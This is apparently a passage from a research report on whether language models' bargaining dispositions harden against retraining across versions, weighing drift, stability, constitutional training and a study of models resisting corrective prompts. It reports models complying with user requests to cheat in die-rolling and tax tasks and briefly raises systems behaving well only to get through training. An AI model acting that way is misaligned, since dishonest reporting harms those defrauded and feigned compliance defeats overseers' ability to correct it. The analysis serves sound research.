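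The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming likelihood, and it thinks the stakes are high enough to justify work on the remaining risk. It also allows that early attitudes might have a weaker effect, influencing later incentives without determining them. It concedes that nobody knows how well evidence from current models will carry over to future ones.

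Most of these arguments are about commitments that would hold because a system can't or won't go back on them, not because its weights resist training. The models in the game studies made no binding commitments on behalf of their successors, so the changes between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini neither support nor undermine the arguments about commitments. Only the argument about systems that behave well just to get through training predicts hardening in this report's sense, and none of the game studies tests for it.

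### The argument from drift

A sceptic could argue that several models' bargaining dispositions had not hardened, because hardened dispositions would have survived into later versions. Cooperation in OpenAI's mini series fell from 50 to 6 per cent, and the near-constant defection of Gemini 2.0 Flash had disappeared by Gemini 3 Flash.

The argument works only if the later version started from the earlier one's weights. Even if GPT-4.1 Mini's cooperation had become almost impossible to train away, GPT-5 Mini could still defect if OpenAI pretrained it from scratch, because it would not have inherited the earlier model's weights. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it pretrained GPT-5 Mini from scratch. If it did, the drop in cooperation is not evidence of how GPT-4.1 Mini would have responded to more training.

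A developer can also address hardening by pretraining a new model, though this is expensive. A disposition that nobody can train out of one model won't necessarily appear in its replacement. Hardening would be most dangerous in a system that its owner can't afford to replace or can't replace in time.

Some evidence comes from the Nemotron lineage in CoopShift, where each checkpoint did inherit its predecessor's weights. Liu and colleagues found that its cooperation rate could still change after pretraining, but the last three rounds of training each moved it by 2 points or less. This could be hardening, since the rate swung widely at first and then settled. But the last three rounds trained the model on mathematics, code and software repair, which may have had little effect on how it played. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give every checkpoint the same amount of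 training against cooperation.

The argument also depends on which disposition it is about, because a model's average cooperation can change while a narrower habit stays the same. For example, OpenAI's larger models rarely forgave a defection in any version, even though their overall cooperation changed.

The newer Claude and Gemini models rarely forgave either. They presumably share no weights with OpenAI's models, so resistance inside one set of weights can't be the general explanation. All these models may have learned from similar text that a good player answers defection with defection.

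Affonso describes the models' dispositions as "neither deliberately designed nor currently monitored". That is an inference from outside the companies, but no developer is publicly known to have tried to correct how its models play these games. The changes on record therefore happened alongside training for other purposes. The record includes no failed corrections, which would support hardening, and no successful ones by a developer, which would count against it.

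An unintended change doesn't show that anyone controls a model's dispositions. Drift makes a bad disposition less likely to last by default, but it may also undo a correction in the next version. If cooperation can fall by 44 points as a side effect, it could fall again after a developer has restored it.

The sceptic's evidence does refute the simpler claim that a series of models keeps its bargaining style unless someone sets out to change it. OpenAI's mini series and Google's Flash series both changed their bargaining style between versions.

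### The argument from stability

The four larger Claude models are the best evidence for the opposite view. They cooperated in about 70 per cent of decisions, and this rate hardly changed from version 4.5 to 4.6.

Affonso also compared the explanations that models wrote while playing. From a sample of 41,520 texts, Affonso scored each text on the words that were frequent in it but rare elsewhere, and reduced the scores to 384 numbers. Averaging these gave each model a position, so that models with similar vocabularies lay close together. A silhouette score then shows how well a model fits with others from the same developer:

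s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

Here a is the model's distance from its own developer's other models, and b is its distance from the nearest other developer's models. The score is positive if the model is closest to its own developer's models and negative if it is closer to another developer's. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, so they were about half as far from one another as from the nearest other developer's models. The scores of OpenAI's smaller models ranged from −0.54 to −0.68. Anthropic's models also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models.

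This shows similar writing more than similar play. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to the tight Anthropic group even though it cooperated much less often than Sonnet and Opus. The comparison with OpenAI is also uneven. Two of the six Anthropic entries are the same Haiku model with thinking off and on, and all six come from versions 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI's smaller models come from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generations, so their vocabulary had more opportunity to change.

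Still, the larger Claude models' cooperation rates did stay close together, and hardening is one of several possible reasons. Anthropic may have used much the same data and methods for both versions. The 4.6 models may have started from the 4.5 weights, with nothing in the extra training that disturbed how they cooperate. Or too little time may have passed for much to change, since only a few months separated the two versions. These explanations predict different things about a later version:

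| Explanation | If the later version starts from the same weights | If the developer pretrains again | If the developer trains against cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening | Cooperation stays near 70% | No prediction | Little effect, and less than on an earlier checkpoint |
| Unchanged training recipe | Stays near 70% until the recipe changes | Stays near 70% if the recipe is the same | Ordinary effect |
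| Shared weights, undisturbed so far | Stays near 70% unless other training disturbs it | May be very different | Ordinary effect |
| Short interval | Moves further away with each version | May be very different | Ordinary effect |

If a model cooperates at the same rate from one version to the next, the disposition may have hardened, or training may have left the relevant weights undisturbed. However many releases are stable, they can't show which explanation is right unless someone has trained against the disposition. If cooperation stayed near 70 per cent after Anthropic had pretrained a new network, that would be evidence that the training recipe produces it, because the old weights would be gone.

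A short interval between versions is not enough to explain the stability. Cooperation more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which are also neighbouring versions, though OpenAI may have changed more between those two than Anthropic did between its own.

The Claude models were mostly stable between versions, but Claude Sonnet became much more cooperative in the last round, apparently without anyone intending it. An unchanged training recipe, perhaps combined with shared weights, seems the most likely explanation for the overall stability. This would require nothing unusual about the weights and would still allow details such as last-round play to change.

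### How a disposition can pass to a new model

If Anthropic's training method is responsible, some part of it must carry the disposition from one model to the next, and a written description of how the model should behave could do this. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models are consistent because of constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers using a list of written principles, and a model judges which answers follow them best. Affonso acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause.

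Suppose a developer's principles for a model include treating others fairly and keeping its word. The developer can train one network on these principles, discard it, and train a new one on the same principles. Both networks might cooperate, even though no weights passed between them and neither would resist retraining. If the developer rewrote the principles, the next model's disposition to cooperate could change.

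A list of principles is unlikely to determine everything a model does in a game. Anthropic presumably trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar principles, but Haiku 4.5 cooperated less, even after a correction for their different opponents. The principles also probably don't specify what to do in round ten of a prisoner's dilemma. They might make a model generally inclined toward fairness, with other parts of the training determining the details.

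Habits may also pass from one version to the next through text written by earlier models. A developer can have an existing model write example answers, select the good ones and train a new model to imitate them. The new model may then pick up habits that nobody was selecting for. Tewolde and colleagues similarly speculated that newer models defect without reasoning because they have trained on the reasoning of earlier ones. Cooperation could spread the same way, since Mistral 7B began to cooperate in several games after training on written reasoning from just one of them.

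How long a disposition would last this way depends on how much of it each model passes on. Suppose a model cooperates 40 points more than it would without its predecessor's text, and each new model inherits half the effect. The difference shrinks to 20 points in the next version, then 10, then 5. If each model passed on the whole effect, the difference would stay at 40 points indefinitely. From the outside this would look like hardening, but the developer could end it by choosing different text.

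### Do newer models resist correction more?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) supports a much narrower claim than the one Affonso cites it for. Affonso cites it as showing that newer models are "more resistant to corrective interventions than older ones", which would be more direct evidence of hardening, and suggests that this may affect how the models' strategic dispositions interact with owners' instructions.

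The study used a die-rolling task in which a player sees ten rolls and earns one cent for each point reported, and so can earn more by lying. People wrote instructions for an agent that would report on their behalf. Köbis and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 55 sets of instructions that asked for full cheating, which meant reporting a six every time. Llama complied with 79 per cent of these requests, and the other models each complied with 98 per cent.

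The researchers tried to stop the cheating by adding one of three messages to the prompt. The first said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, the second said that inaccurate reports of die rolls are a form of dishonesty, and the third prohibited false reports outright. They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six combinations. The other three models mostly continued, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions.

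"Older models" therefore means GPT-4 alone, and the three newer models come from three different developers. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o share a developer, and one pair is too few to establish a trend, even for responses to prompts.

The difference was also less clear in a second task, in which people reported income taxed at 35 per cent for the Red Cross. Without a corrective message, all four models usually complied with requests for full cheating. But when any of the three messages came at the end of the user's instructions, all the models except Llama mostly reported honestly. Köbis and colleagues say the reason for GPT-4's greater responsiveness is unclear, and suggest newer models may have been trained more strongly to please their users.

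The corrections in these experiments were instructions, with no retraining. Each competed with a user's explicit request to cheat, so the results show which instruction the model followed. In the die-rolling task, the newer models mostly ignored the prohibition when it was in the system prompt but mostly obeyed it when the same words came at the end of the user's message. If the models had a fixed disposition to lie, the position of the prohibition would not have mattered.

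Resistance to a prompt is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to training. A model's behaviour might stay the same when the prompt contains a warning, yet change completely after a little fine-tuning. Another model might follow every warning but keep its old behaviour whenever the warning is missing, however much training it gets. Newer models also don't resist all prompt changes, since GPT-5.2's cooperation still depended heavily on whether its persona was written as prose or as a list.

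The finding matters more to a firm that uses a model it can't retrain. Such a firm has to rely on prompts, so any behaviour that prompts don't change will last as long as the firm uses that model, even if the developer could easily remove it.

### What customers and institutions could keep in place

A firm might also choose to keep a disposition that harms others. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people select an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a human. If customers for negotiation agents choose the same way, developers will have little reason to correct a profitable fault. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users copied whichever agents earned the most, which shows how customers' choices could spread exploitative strategies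 without further training.

A disposition that persists because there is demand for it need not be permanent. It could disappear if suppliers refused to deal with agents that have it, if a law banned the behaviour, or if partners learned to defend themselves. None of these changes would affect how easily the model could be retrained, so the persistence of a profitable disposition is poor evidence of hardening.

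Forethought's *AGI and lock-in* considers persistence on a much longer timescale. It argues that AGI will make it technically feasible to build long-lived institutions that pursue almost any of a wide variety of goals, so important features of the future could become fixed relatively soon. The argument is about institutions in general, not companies that sell or use language models, but it suggests how a bargaining policy could outlast many versions. An institution could test every new model against the policy and retrain any that departed from it. Retraining would be easier if the models' dispositions had not hardened.
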